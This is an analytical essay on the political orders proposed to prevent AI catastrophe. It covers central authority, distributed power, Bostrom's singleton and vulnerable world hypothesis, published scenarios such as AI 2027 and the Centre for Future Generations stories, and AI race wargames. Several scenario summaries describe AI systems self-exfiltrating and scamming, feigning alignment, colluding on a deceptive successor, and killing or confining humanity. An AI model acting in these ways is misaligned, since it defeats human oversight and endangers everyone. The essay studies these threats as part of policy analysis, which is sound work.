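# Political arrangements proposed as alternatives to AI catastrophe

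## What AI catastrophe scenarios assume about power

Proposals for preventing a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) are mostly about power, specifically who may build advanced AI and who may stop them. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) notes that hundreds of scientists, developers and public figures have warned that AI could lead to human extinction. People who take the warning seriously usually propose a political order to prevent it. Some want a world body that can forbid dangerous projects, while others want a treaty between the United States and China. Others would spread AI among many owners, and a few would give final authority to AI systems. These proposals conflict, and some writers regard an order that others propose as one of the catastrophes to avoid. Much of the disagreement comes from the scenarios, because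 anyone who describes how AI could end in disaster has to assume something about who holds power and how much time there would be to intervene.

Most of the scenarios depend on AI more capable than today's systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the field's vocabulary, defines it slightly more strictly, as AI that greatly exceeds human performance.

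### The dangers

The oldest worry is that people lose control of the AI itself. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than a hundred experts, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend, makes this more likely. Such aims can arise by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A catastrophe would require a system with the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting in which it has the access to do damage. People decide on the setting, so even this danger, the most technical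 one, is partly political. Some experts think extinction is plausible, while others expect that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour or that the necessary abilities will never arrive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports evidence that present systems already use limited abilities to undermine human control in certain scenarios.

A malicious or reckless person can misuse an AI system even if it isn't misaligned. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which hoped to bring about the end of the world, killed 13 people in a chemical attack on the Tokyo subway. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, fear that AI assistants could give groups like this the expertise to make a pandemic virus. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing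 could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, points out in his 2026 essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that attackers must also obtain materials and manufacture a weapon undetected, though he thinks biological weapons depend more on information than other kinds do.

States racing to build superintelligence could go to war before anyone has built it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) links this danger to the view, as old as Thucydides, that uneven growth and the resulting shifts of power are a cause of war. A state that expects a rival to dominate it soon has a reason to act first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes leaders who take preventive action because they fear a rival's "strategic monopoly" on power. A state that is ahead may also be tempted to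 attack. In a scenario that Barak sketches, the side that strikes first believes it has a lead that will not last.

A few people could also use AI to seize power, in one country or in all of them. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. In Barak's example, AI systems doing the same work would not leak documents or resign when told to go after a government's opponents. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an extreme version, "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system subverts the existing political and military authorities.

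People could also lose their influence without a coup or an AI rebellion. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on human work, and that this dependence weakens as AI replaces workers.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes among extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live on, even in comfort, but have no realistic way to regain influence over civilisation's direction. A measure that prevents one of these outcomes may not prevent another. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 12% for dangerous AI capabilities, 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 11% for the centralisation of power, even assuming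 that governments and firms would take cost-effective precautions. These estimates are too close to show which danger should come first, which is a problem for any political programme built around only one. Respondents also gave environmental harm a 12% chance, so "catastrophic" in this survey probably includes harms far less severe than the end of civilisation.

### From a danger to an arrangement

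Writers usually name a danger, infer what must be prevented and who would have to be stopped, and then pick an arrangement that could stop them. Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy shows how much the second step can vary. They sort scenarios in which AI kills nearly everyone by who intends the killing: states, institutions such as companies, individuals, the AI, or nobody. Each case would require restraining a different party.

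Take a model that any of fifty firms could build and that would, once released, let a small group make a pandemic virus. Suppose each firm decides independently and has a 2% chance of releasing it. The chance that all fifty hold back is 0.98 to the fiftieth power, or about 36%. So there is a 64% chance that at least one firm releases the model, although each firm taken alone is 98% safe. Hendrycks and colleagues make the point without the arithmetic: in such situations the group least averse to risk may decide the outcome for everybody. If forty-nine of the firms could be relied on never to release the model, the risk would fall from 64% to 2%, but the last firm could still cause the disaster alone. (Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" extends this kind of reasoning from AI to technology in general.)

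This argument supports the claim that somebody must be able to stop the fiftieth firm, or else that the world must be able to withstand what that firm does. It does not establish that one body needs authority over all fifty. A world regulator might stop the firm, but so might the few governments on whose territory the firms operate, if they agree on a ban and can check that the others are keeping it. Suppliers of the chips and computing capacity that training requires might also refuse to sell. And if early detection of new viruses and rapid vaccines made an outbreak survivable, the case for stopping every firm would be much weaker.

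The argument for merging AI owners into one licensed project can reverse if the danger is a model that helps its owner seize a government, rather than one that helps a terrorist make a virus. Fifty owners who can each resist the others protect against such a seizure, and merging them removes that protection. Barak argues more generally that measures against one scenario may make another worse, and sees the conflict most clearly between controlling access to AI and distributing it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend restricting access to the most dangerous systems, but they also warn that keeping AI in the hands of a trusted minority could become an overcorrection and entrench a totalitarian regime.

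Critch and Tsimerman observe that any means of prevention requires the power to prevent to exist somewhere, whether in one place or in many. They call this a tautology, and their paper does not address where the power should sit. Authors who do address that question seldom list their premises, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) does. It favours a long international halt to dangerous AI development, and it openly assumes that alignment is a hard technical problem, that advanced AI could easily lead to conflict, and that states could agree on a halt. It adds that these assumptions lead to much less optimism about a stable world with several AI powers. Readers who think alignment is easier, or that a halt is politically hopeless, can therefore identify which assumption they reject.

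### Speed and the size of a lead

How many parties hold power after advanced AI arrives depends heavily on how fast AI improves. An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. At an ordinary pace, a laboratory's three-month lead over its nearest rival matters little, because the rival reaches the same point three months later. If AI systems make research progress ten times faster, the leader makes two and a half years of ordinary progress in those three months.

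A lead may then become a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to let its holder dominate the world. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which examines the case for racing to superintelligence, notes that a decisive military advantage would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. If progress were gradual, other states could build their own systems and keep rough parity. Scenarios in which the first developer takes everything therefore assume that progress is abrupt and that superiority in AI becomes military superiority before anyone can respond. Other scenarios don't need these assumptions, because an AI system could cause a catastrophe without a decisive advantage, for instance by wrecking both civilisation and itself.

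*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a state that uses its advantage to stop every other AI programme, by threat or by force, while promising to leave other countries' affairs alone and to share the peaceful benefits. The result would be a unipolar order, with one dominant power, rather than a multipolar order, with several of comparable strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* uses the language of international relations to describe a move from anarchy, where no government stands above states, to hierarchy.

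Two further terms describe arrangements that people propose, rather than outcomes a race might produce. A central authority is one body able to make and enforce binding decisions about AI for the whole world. Distributed power is an order in which many states, firms, people or AI systems hold power and none can overrule all the rest. Its characteristic weakness is the multipolar trap, a competition in which each party does something that harms everyone, because any party that abstains loses. For example, a firm is in a multipolar trap when it drops a safety test because its competitors have dropped theirs.

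The speed of AI progress also limits when people can choose between these orders. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that decisions would come far faster than human institutions are designed to handle, and that some solutions, including agreements to share power, cannot wait for an aligned superintelligence to work them out.

### Bostrom's singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) names the extreme case of concentrated power. A singleton is a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its powers include preventing any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

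Bostrom's definition of a singleton leaves open who or what the agency is. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom also counts a world whose advanced cultures have all converged on the same values, or one with a single self-enforcing moral code, whose followers favour one another and so give everyone else a reason to join. A singleton therefore need not be a world government, and it need not be tyrannical or internally uniform. It may contain many different independent agents with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives may decide its goals.

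Bostrom's case for a singleton rests on the ability of any singleton to solve global coordination problems. A good singleton could end arms races, and one that people set up in advance could stop a single state or clique from using a technological lead against everyone else. The case against is that "all the eggs are in one basket". When one state among many fails, its neighbours may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and better-run societies offer a model for reform. These remedies depend on independent societies outside the state, and a bad singleton would have none. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that civilisation would eventually form a singleton, citing the long growth of political units from bands to nation states, but called the question open. This trend is weak evidence that a singleton will form, since every earlier union still had rivals outside it.

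### Number, constraint and reversibility

Arguments about centralised and distributed AI often conflate three questions: how many decision-makers there are, how constrained each one is, and whether the arrangement can be reversed.

The number of power centres depends on whether they are counted nationally or globally. If every American AGI effort merged into one government project, there would be one centre in the United States but still several in the world. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) therefore recommends that such a project prepare for a nuclear-armed adversary threatening strikes to stop it. It also recommends planning against an internal coup, because the few people who oversee the systems could use them to take power.

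Constraints on power, meaning others' ability to inspect its holders, refuse their orders or remove them, are separate from the number of holders. A world republic has as many centres of power as a world dictatorship, and a hundred firms have as many as a hundred warlords, but independent courts can constrain the republic and enforceable law can constrain the firms. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How experts think AI will change the global balance of power* treats the concentration or diffusion of the most advanced AI as one variable and the governance that develops around it as another. Barak's preferred safeguard, which also concerns constraint more than number, is for legislatures, courts and the press to have strong AI of their own, so that oversight keeps pace with a government that uses it.

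Reversibility is a separate question. Lock-in is a situation that the people living under it can no longer change. Bostrom thought a singleton might become perpetually stable if surveillance and similar technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. Hendrycks and colleagues add that AI could help a regime survive its dictator's death, a point at which many regimes have fallen. Having many centres of power does not guarantee reversibility either. Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow decline that nobody can reverse, even if no single ruler takes power, because anyone who tries loses to competitors who do not. Sienicki and Sienicki look instead at whether people keep certain safeguards, namely effective decision rights, alternatives to the systems they rely on, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

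If any government can leave a ban on dangerous models at short notice, the ban may fail just when one of them most wants to leave, and the fiftieth firm could then build one. An authority strong enough to prevent withdrawal comes closer to having the first of Bostrom's two powers, the ability to defeat any threat to its supremacy. On a strict reading, even a democratic singleton has that ability, because a vote by its citizens to dissolve it would take effect only if those who run it chose to honour the result.

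## The political outcomes that published scenarios describe

Several groups have written scenarios of how events involving advanced AI might unfold. Most offer them as planning aids rather than predictions. Each scenario has to end somewhere, so it has to settle who is in charge at the end and whether anyone could still remove them.

### Who rules after superintelligence

The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve "aftermath" scenarios for a world that has built superintelligence or has failed or refused to. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) briefly summarizes each. The scenarios are end states, and Tegmark is mainly interested in what living in them would be like.

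AI holds the decisive power in six of the twelve scenarios, and people could not take it back in any of them. In Benevolent Dictator, everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. In Protector God, the AI hides so well that many people doubt it exists, and it intervenes only in ways that leave them feeling in control of their lives. In Zookeeper, an omnipotent AI keeps some humans around, and they are unhappy with their fate. In Conquerors, AI gets rid of humanity, while in Descendants it replaces humanity so gracefully that people regard the machines as worthy heirs. In Gatekeeper, the AI's only task is to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence, and it otherwise interferes as little as it can. This makes it an odd case under Bostrom's definition of a singleton, because it can defeat any challenge to its supremacy but has no interest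 in taxes or territory.

Humans stay in charge in three other scenarios. In "Enslaved God," they confine a superintelligence and use it to produce technology and wealth, for good or ill. Only members of the group that controls the machine could change this arrangement. In "1984," a human-led surveillance state permanently bans certain kinds of AI research. In "Reversion," people return to a pre-technological life like that of the Amish.

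Two scenarios, Libertarian Utopia and Egalitarian Utopia, have no ruler. In Libertarian Utopia, property rights keep the peace among humans, cyborgs, superintelligences and "uploads" (human minds running on computers), but only while the superintelligences choose to respect the property of people far weaker than they are. Egalitarian Utopia abolishes property and guarantees everyone an income. According to Innovation Vista, a consultancy that reviewed the book, superintelligence never appears there because nobody has an incentive to build it. In the last of the twelve scenarios, Self-destruction, humanity dies out by other means before superintelligence is built.

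This list includes no treaties or elected governments. The only state in it that stops superintelligence by law is Orwellian, so a reader who assumed the twelve scenarios covered every possibility would conclude that a ban requires tyranny. More recent scenarios include other ways to stop superintelligence.

### How the pace and concentration of development matter

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, works forward from the present in five stories with two endings each. According to the web edition, *The future of AI*, the stories are based on two variables. Progress may be fast, because AI automates AI research, or gradual. Development may be centralised under one dominant actor or spread among competitors.

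In Plateau, progress stalls by late 2026 for lack of data and money, a premise that is already out of date. The leading company bets on one last enormous training run. If the run disappoints, cheap and modest AI spreads widely and society has time to adapt (A Bright Winter). If it succeeds, a rival soon releases a comparable open-weight model, which anybody can download and alter. A research collective then removes the model's safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows (Decentralised Mayhem). Governments ban further open releases of large models, but they cannot recall the one already in circulation.

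In Big AI, a few American firms hold most of the market, and the endings differ in whether customers and governments have another supplier. In the web edition of The Agent Economy, a European company builds a competitive model, so users can switch. In Silicon Blackmail, an American order stops cloud providers anywhere from hosting the training of large open-weight models, so Europe has no good alternative when the firms threaten to leave. The European Union weakens its rules in response in Özcan and colleagues' full text, but in the web edition it refuses and the firms begin to suspend their services. Elections continue in both versions, but governments face severe consequences for regulating the companies.

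Diplomacy depends on an accident in which an AI agent called Nova copies itself out of its maker's control and collects about $140,000, mainly through scams, before the company and the American authorities shut it down. Public alarm brings governments together, and the United States and China later agree to stop companies from releasing more capable models, though both countries keep developing them internally. The better ending, Licensed Utopia, follows a technical breakthrough that lets researchers detect with high accuracy whether a model is being deceptive. Dozens of countries then sign a treaty requiring companies to get a licence to build the most advanced systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects the companies, which also pay a 25% tax that the member states share. A supermajority of those states can raise the limit on capability each year. In Unstable Pause, researchers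 never make this breakthrough. Models stop reasoning in language that people can read, outside researchers have no access to them, and neither government trusts the other to comply. The United States eventually allows a twelve-month "controlled pilot", and China does the same within days.

In Arms Race, the United States and China both run secret national AI projects. China proposes a pause on military AI, and the United States refuses because nobody could verify it. If China then invades Taiwan, automated command systems retaliate within seconds and the fighting spreads to data centres on both mainlands (the Hot War ending). If it blockades the island instead, there is time for ultimatums, nuclear threats and finally concessions (the Multipolar World ending). Outside auditors then monitor a fragile truce. The European Union argues that it cannot monitor what it does not understand, gets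 its own advanced AI, and becomes a third rival bloc.

The endings of Big AI and Arms Race depend on political decisions, while those of Plateau and Diplomacy depend mostly on a research result that no government controls. Licensed Utopia is therefore weaker support for a licensing treaty than it first appears, because the treaty comes after scientists have solved the hardest technical problem.

The method that the Centre for Future Generations used to build its scenarios also limits what readers can infer from them. The team began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research three times faster and whether at least twenty countries have a binding safety agreement. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers, it discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest, without assigning probabilities. It left out futures in which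 powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. The Decentralised Mayhem scenario is therefore not evidence that open models lead to disorder. The team had also assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, and it wrote Multipolar World after outside experts suggested a long standoff instead.

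RAND, an American research organisation, focuses more on which country gains. Its 2025 report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, presents eight scenarios. In "Cold War 2", as Geopolitic.ro (2025) summarises it, decentralised development of AGI strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States and leaves others behind. In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts AGI development after a large-scale AI malfunction.

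The New '90s and Big AI describe similar concentrations of AI in American hands. RAND counts this as a gain for the United States, but Özcan and colleagues find that several American states cannot regulate the firms either. Such concentration empowers a country only if its government can control the companies that own the AI. In both The Corked Bottle and Diplomacy, countries cooperate only after an accident has frightened them. Neither scenario explains how they could reach an agreement if the first serious accident left no chance to respond.

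### Endings in which AI systems take the decisions

The Centre's fifth scenario, Take-off, describes an intelligence explosion. By 2030 AI systems run entire organisations, and human leaders mostly approve the systems' recommendations because they have learned that these are nearly always right. In a tolerable ending, The Cognitive Revolution, a de facto world government begins to form as AI systems coordinate among nations. The systems consult people regularly but no longer act only in human interests, and humanity slows down to consider what future it wants.

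In Loss of Control, the AI systems have only pretended to share human aims. In early 2032, small drones assassinate dozens of political and corporate leaders, and the survivors and replacements all push for more robot factories. The AI systems have conflicting goals, so they negotiate and build a successor, Descendent, that pursues a weighted compromise between those goals. People live on in comfortable enclaves that they are not allowed to leave, and by 2196 only 220 million remain. The two endings differ in whether the AI systems were aligned, which nobody in the story can tell until after people have handed over the decisions.

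*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, covers similar material in more detail and has two endings. In late 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its most advanced system is misaligned, while a Chinese competitor is only months behind. A small committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using the system.

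In the race ending of "AI 2027", the company keeps using its misaligned AI system. The system designs a successor that is loyal to it, and the successor wins the trust of the company and the government. The United States and China build up robot armies, then appear to make peace through a treaty that will be enforced by a new AI, which both sides' systems designed together. The two rivals have agreed to a central authority, but neither can check what they have agreed to. The treaty is a fraud, because the new AI serves the two misaligned systems that made it. In 2030 it kills humanity with biological weapons.

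In the slowdown ending, the committee shuts the suspect system down and returns to older, more transparent models. The president moves rival American companies' compute to OpenBrain to preserve the country's lead. OpenBrain eventually builds a superintelligence that is aligned in the sense that it does what the committee wants. China's AI is misaligned and betrays its government in a secret deal with the American AI. An uprising supported by drones later topples the Communist Party, and countries join a federal world government that is called the United Nations but that the United States plainly controls. Humans survive and grow rich. The world government formally holds power, but that power depends on a superintelligence that a few executives and officials direct and that most of humanity had no part in choosing.

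AI 2027 does not recommend its slowdown ending. Its writers tried to add a third ending closer to their hopes, in which both leading projects stop after finding strong evidence of misalignment, and governments pause development for anywhere from one year to twenty or more under a treaty enforced through control of compute. Many different parties would share control of the AGI project, and a large part of humanity would have some vote on its final aims. The writers found it hard to make this ending feel realistic. That is weak evidence against it, since sudden policy changes often look implausible before they happen, but it suggests that they could not name the events that would lead there.

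Descendent closely resembles the treaty AI in the race ending. In both stories, misaligned systems with different goals bargain and build a joint successor. The similarity is not independent confirmation, because Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, another of *AI 2027*'s authors, gave the Centre feedback on its scenarios, as did a RAND researcher. The published sets share assumptions, so their agreement should count for less than it would if they had been written independently.

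### One centre or many, reversible or not

The table sorts these outcomes by how many parties hold final power and by whether the people living under each arrangement could change it. Few scenarios address the second question directly, so several placements are inferences.

| Who holds final power | People could change it | Doubtful, or only some people could | Nobody could |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant centre | (none) | Enslaved God; The New '90s; The Cognitive Revolution; slowdown ending of *AI 2027* | Benevolent Dictator; Protector God; Zookeeper; Gatekeeper; Conquerors; Descendants; 1984; Loss of Control; race ending of *AI 2027* |
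| Several states or firms | Licensed Utopia; The Corked Bottle | Silicon Blackmail; Unstable Pause; Hot War; Multipolar World; Cold War 2 | (none) |
| Many holders, or no ruler | A Bright Winter; The Agent Economy | Libertarian Utopia; Egalitarian Utopia; Reversion; Decentralised Mayhem | (none) |
| No one left | (none) | (none) | Self-destruction |

Apart from Self-destruction, every outcome in the last column has a single centre, and no outcome with a single centre is clearly reversible. This is weaker evidence against central authority than it may seem, because most of the single centres are AI systems that no human institution could restrain, and none is a world body that answers to voters, such as Bostrom's democratic world republic. Authors who write to warn people also have little reason to describe a world parliament that works well and uneventfully. The table also has no scenario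 that fully describes the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear, which would belong in the last column beside "many holders".

### What happens when people play the parts

A role-playing game lets players decide some of what governments do, whereas in a written scenario the author decides all of it. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report on 43 games of Intelligence Rising that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

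Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet or Tencent. Each turn represents two years. Each team chooses up to two political moves and divides its AI research effort among projects without knowing the others' choices, and it may keep some of its own choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. Any team that deploys it must roll dice to find out whether it is safe.

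More than one team often reached that point on the final turn, so the result was multipolar. Each team rolled separately, and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending for everyone. This is the same problem as with the fifty firms, but with fewer players. Games occasionally ended early because one side gained a decisive strategic advantage, usually through cyber power. Companies typically joined their own country's government, forming an American bloc and a Chinese bloc. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons.

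Agreements to slow down or to develop AI jointly were rare and fragile. When the teams had a treaty, the facilitator could secretly ask each one whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. No team in any game delayed deploying a finished system because of immediate safety worries, although the facilitator offered that choice almost every time. Many of the players knew the dangers well, and at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked on AI development or governance or were training to. Some teams paused before anyone had reached AGI, and those games often went better. If governments and companies behave like the players, an agreement would have to take effect well before AGI is within reach.

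There are good reasons to be cautious about these findings. They are the recollections of three facilitators who had helped design the game, judged the players' moves and then wrote the paper. The facilitators had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and they describe most patterns with words like "often" instead of counts. The finding that governments reacted too slowly is also partly a product of the rules, because the designers made AI advance faster than they expected in reality and made companies outpace governments unless the governments acted early.

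The players were also a narrow group, mostly from Europe and the United States, and many felt less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. Their portrayal of China as at least as careful about safety as the United States is therefore poor evidence of how careful Beijing is. Agreements tended to collapse after the American presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, but this is also poor evidence of what would really happen, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that even American players struggled to switch between the two roles.

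Such games can expose motives that someone planning alone might miss, because each team has to respond to opponents who are also planning. They cannot estimate how likely a war or a treaty is. RAND's newer "Day After AGI" exercises test how one government might respond more than how several would interact. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes sessions in which participants work through a single crisis for American security with a simulated National Security Advisor.

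The Intelligence Rising facilitators were struck most by how fear motivates the side that is losing. Even a safe AI system in a rival's hands can look to that side like the end of its own form of government, and some games with excellent safety work ended in war for this reason. The facilitators came to believe that when one power is about to dominate, a good outcome requires a prior agreement guaranteeing the autonomy of democratic and non-democratic states alike. They also saw that such an agreement would be hard to enforce. If China promised that Western states could still develop their own technology even if it got there first, something would have to stop it from breaking the promise once it had won. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this would require technical limits inside the AI systems and a way for outsiders to verify them, and therefore more cooperation on national security secrets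 than rival states have ever attempted.

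## The argument that only strong global control prevents catastrophe

In many of these scenarios and games, one careless or hostile party was enough to ruin the outcome for everyone. Some writers conclude that preventing catastrophe requires a power that can stop any party, anywhere. Nick Bostrom reaches this conclusion from the possibility that new technologies might make mass destruction easy, and others from the way competition can push people into harm that none of them wants.

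### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

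The main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes", in which Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have persuaded other physicists to keep the easy method secret without telling them what it was. If the American government had banned nuclear physics, dismissed researchers would have wondered why, and some would have worked out the method. Scientists abroad would have found it independently. After the first cities exploded, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and paid informants. Bostrom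 calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, order collapses and the fighting stops only when nobody can assemble a bomb any more.

*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), makes this less far-fetched by estimating that electricity equal to the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000. An American B83 bomb cost about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars, excluding upkeep. Energy was therefore never the obstacle, and cities are protected instead by the difficulty of making the nuclear material, a fact of nature that people discovered rather than chose.

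Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to prevent every serious crime. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary widely, so that many actors follow their own interest and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

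Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation well below extinction, at an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. Such an event would be unprecedented. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and the Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15% or less. Bostrom chose this threshold because a disaster of this size would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic countermeasures.

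### Four kinds of vulnerability

| Type | Bostrom's example | How devastation happens | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Easy nukes | So many people can cause mass destruction that some of them do | Preventive policing in every country |
| Type-2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to use destructive power | Global governance |
| Type-2b | Worse global warming | A great many people each gain from doing slight damage | Global governance, sometimes with closer surveillance |
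| Type-0 | Surprising strangelets | Well-meaning people use a technology whose danger they have missed | More caution, if everybody exercises it |

Whether a technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to use and how much harm each use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if they could make a pathogen that kills billions in that time, civilisation probably would not last long.

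In a Type-2a case, a powerful actor has an incentive to cause a catastrophe. Nuclear deterrence became more stable in the mid-1960s, when each superpower could expect to be able to retaliate after a surprise attack, partly because its submarines were so hard to find. Had submarines been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first would have escaped most of the damage, and fear of the other side striking first could have been enough to start a war. In a Type-2b case, no single actor is decisive. Bostrom's example is a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions would warm the world by 15 or 20 degrees.

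A Type-0 disaster would come from bad luck, such as a mistake in a safety calculation. Bostrom's evidence that experts make such mistakes is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that American scientists tested in 1954. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons but had misjudged how one lithium isotope would behave, and the yield was 15. The blast wrecked test equipment and the fallout poisoned people on nearby islands, but it did not threaten civilisation. Twelve years earlier the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations suggested that it would not, and it was fortunate that those were not the calculations with the mistake. (The strangelets in the table are a hypothetical form of matter that a physics experiment might create and that would convert the whole planet.)

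Bostrom thinks the Manhattan Project scientists might have gone ahead even if they had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and had needed ten more years to settle the question, for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. He classes this case as Type-2a because rivalry, rather than a mistake, would have caused the disaster. He puts a race to superintelligence in the same class, since the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to a competitor who accepts more risk.

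### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He sees only limited promise in the first two. The investor Peter Thiel has since cited this list as a warning.

Bostrom counts halting all technology as an existential catastrophe because it would amount to permanent stagnation. Selective restraint makes more sense. Researchers could, for example, avoid laser methods of enriching uranium and work on detecting disease outbreaks instead. Bostrom calls this approach of slowing dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones differential technological development. It gives people more time, but does not help if destruction still has the advantage over protection once the relevant technologies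 are mature.

Changing motives also does little against Type-1 dangers. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a future technology would require one attacker or many thousands to devastate civilisation, and Bostrom treats each tenfold step in that range as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of attackers prevents a disaster only if the required number lies between the old total and the new one. A factor of two covers about three-tenths of a tenfold step, so over a range of three to six steps the risk falls by 5–10%.

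Narrower measures, such as keeping research secret, restricting materials or threatening punishment, each work against some vulnerabilities but not others. Threats cannot deter someone who is willing to die, and nobody can restrict materials that are already in every home.

The remaining options are policing and governance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what thorough policing might involve. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI would examine the recordings as they arrive and alert human officers to suspicious behaviour. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. It would not stop states from attacking one another, so Type-2a dangers require an institution that can prohibit destructive uses of a technology and inspect every country. The worst biological dangers would require both the policing and the institution,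 since even one state that refused to watch its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would leave everybody exposed.

Bostrom acknowledges serious dangers in these remedies. Surveillance could help despots survive and make people timid and conventional, and a captured world government could end political progress. He says little more about the downsides because he considers them well known, and he does not say whether the benefits outweigh them. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He claims that the hypothesis gives people one reason, which others may outweigh, to strengthen policing and global governance. That reason does not favour democratic global governance over other forms, since one dominant superpower that could impose a solution in an emergency would also satisfy it.

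Bostrom doubts that governments could wait for a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys civilization, before building a surveillance system. The system would take years to build, while a blogger could turn last week's biology paper into a recipe for mass destruction. An obvious danger doesn't guarantee agreement either, since decades of negotiation have brought only limited nuclear disarmament. He suggests building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism".

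Bostrom argues that policing and governance together are the only *general* protection, meaning the only one that works against most black balls without anyone knowing beforehand what they will be. This is narrower than the claim that only global control prevents catastrophe, because a particular black ball might have its own remedy. How much the difference matters depends on how well people can predict which dangers are coming.

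### The arithmetic of many actors

The Type-1 argument uses the same calculation as the example of the fifty firms. Suppose that *N* actors each have a chance *p* of causing a disaster in any one year, and that their actions are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

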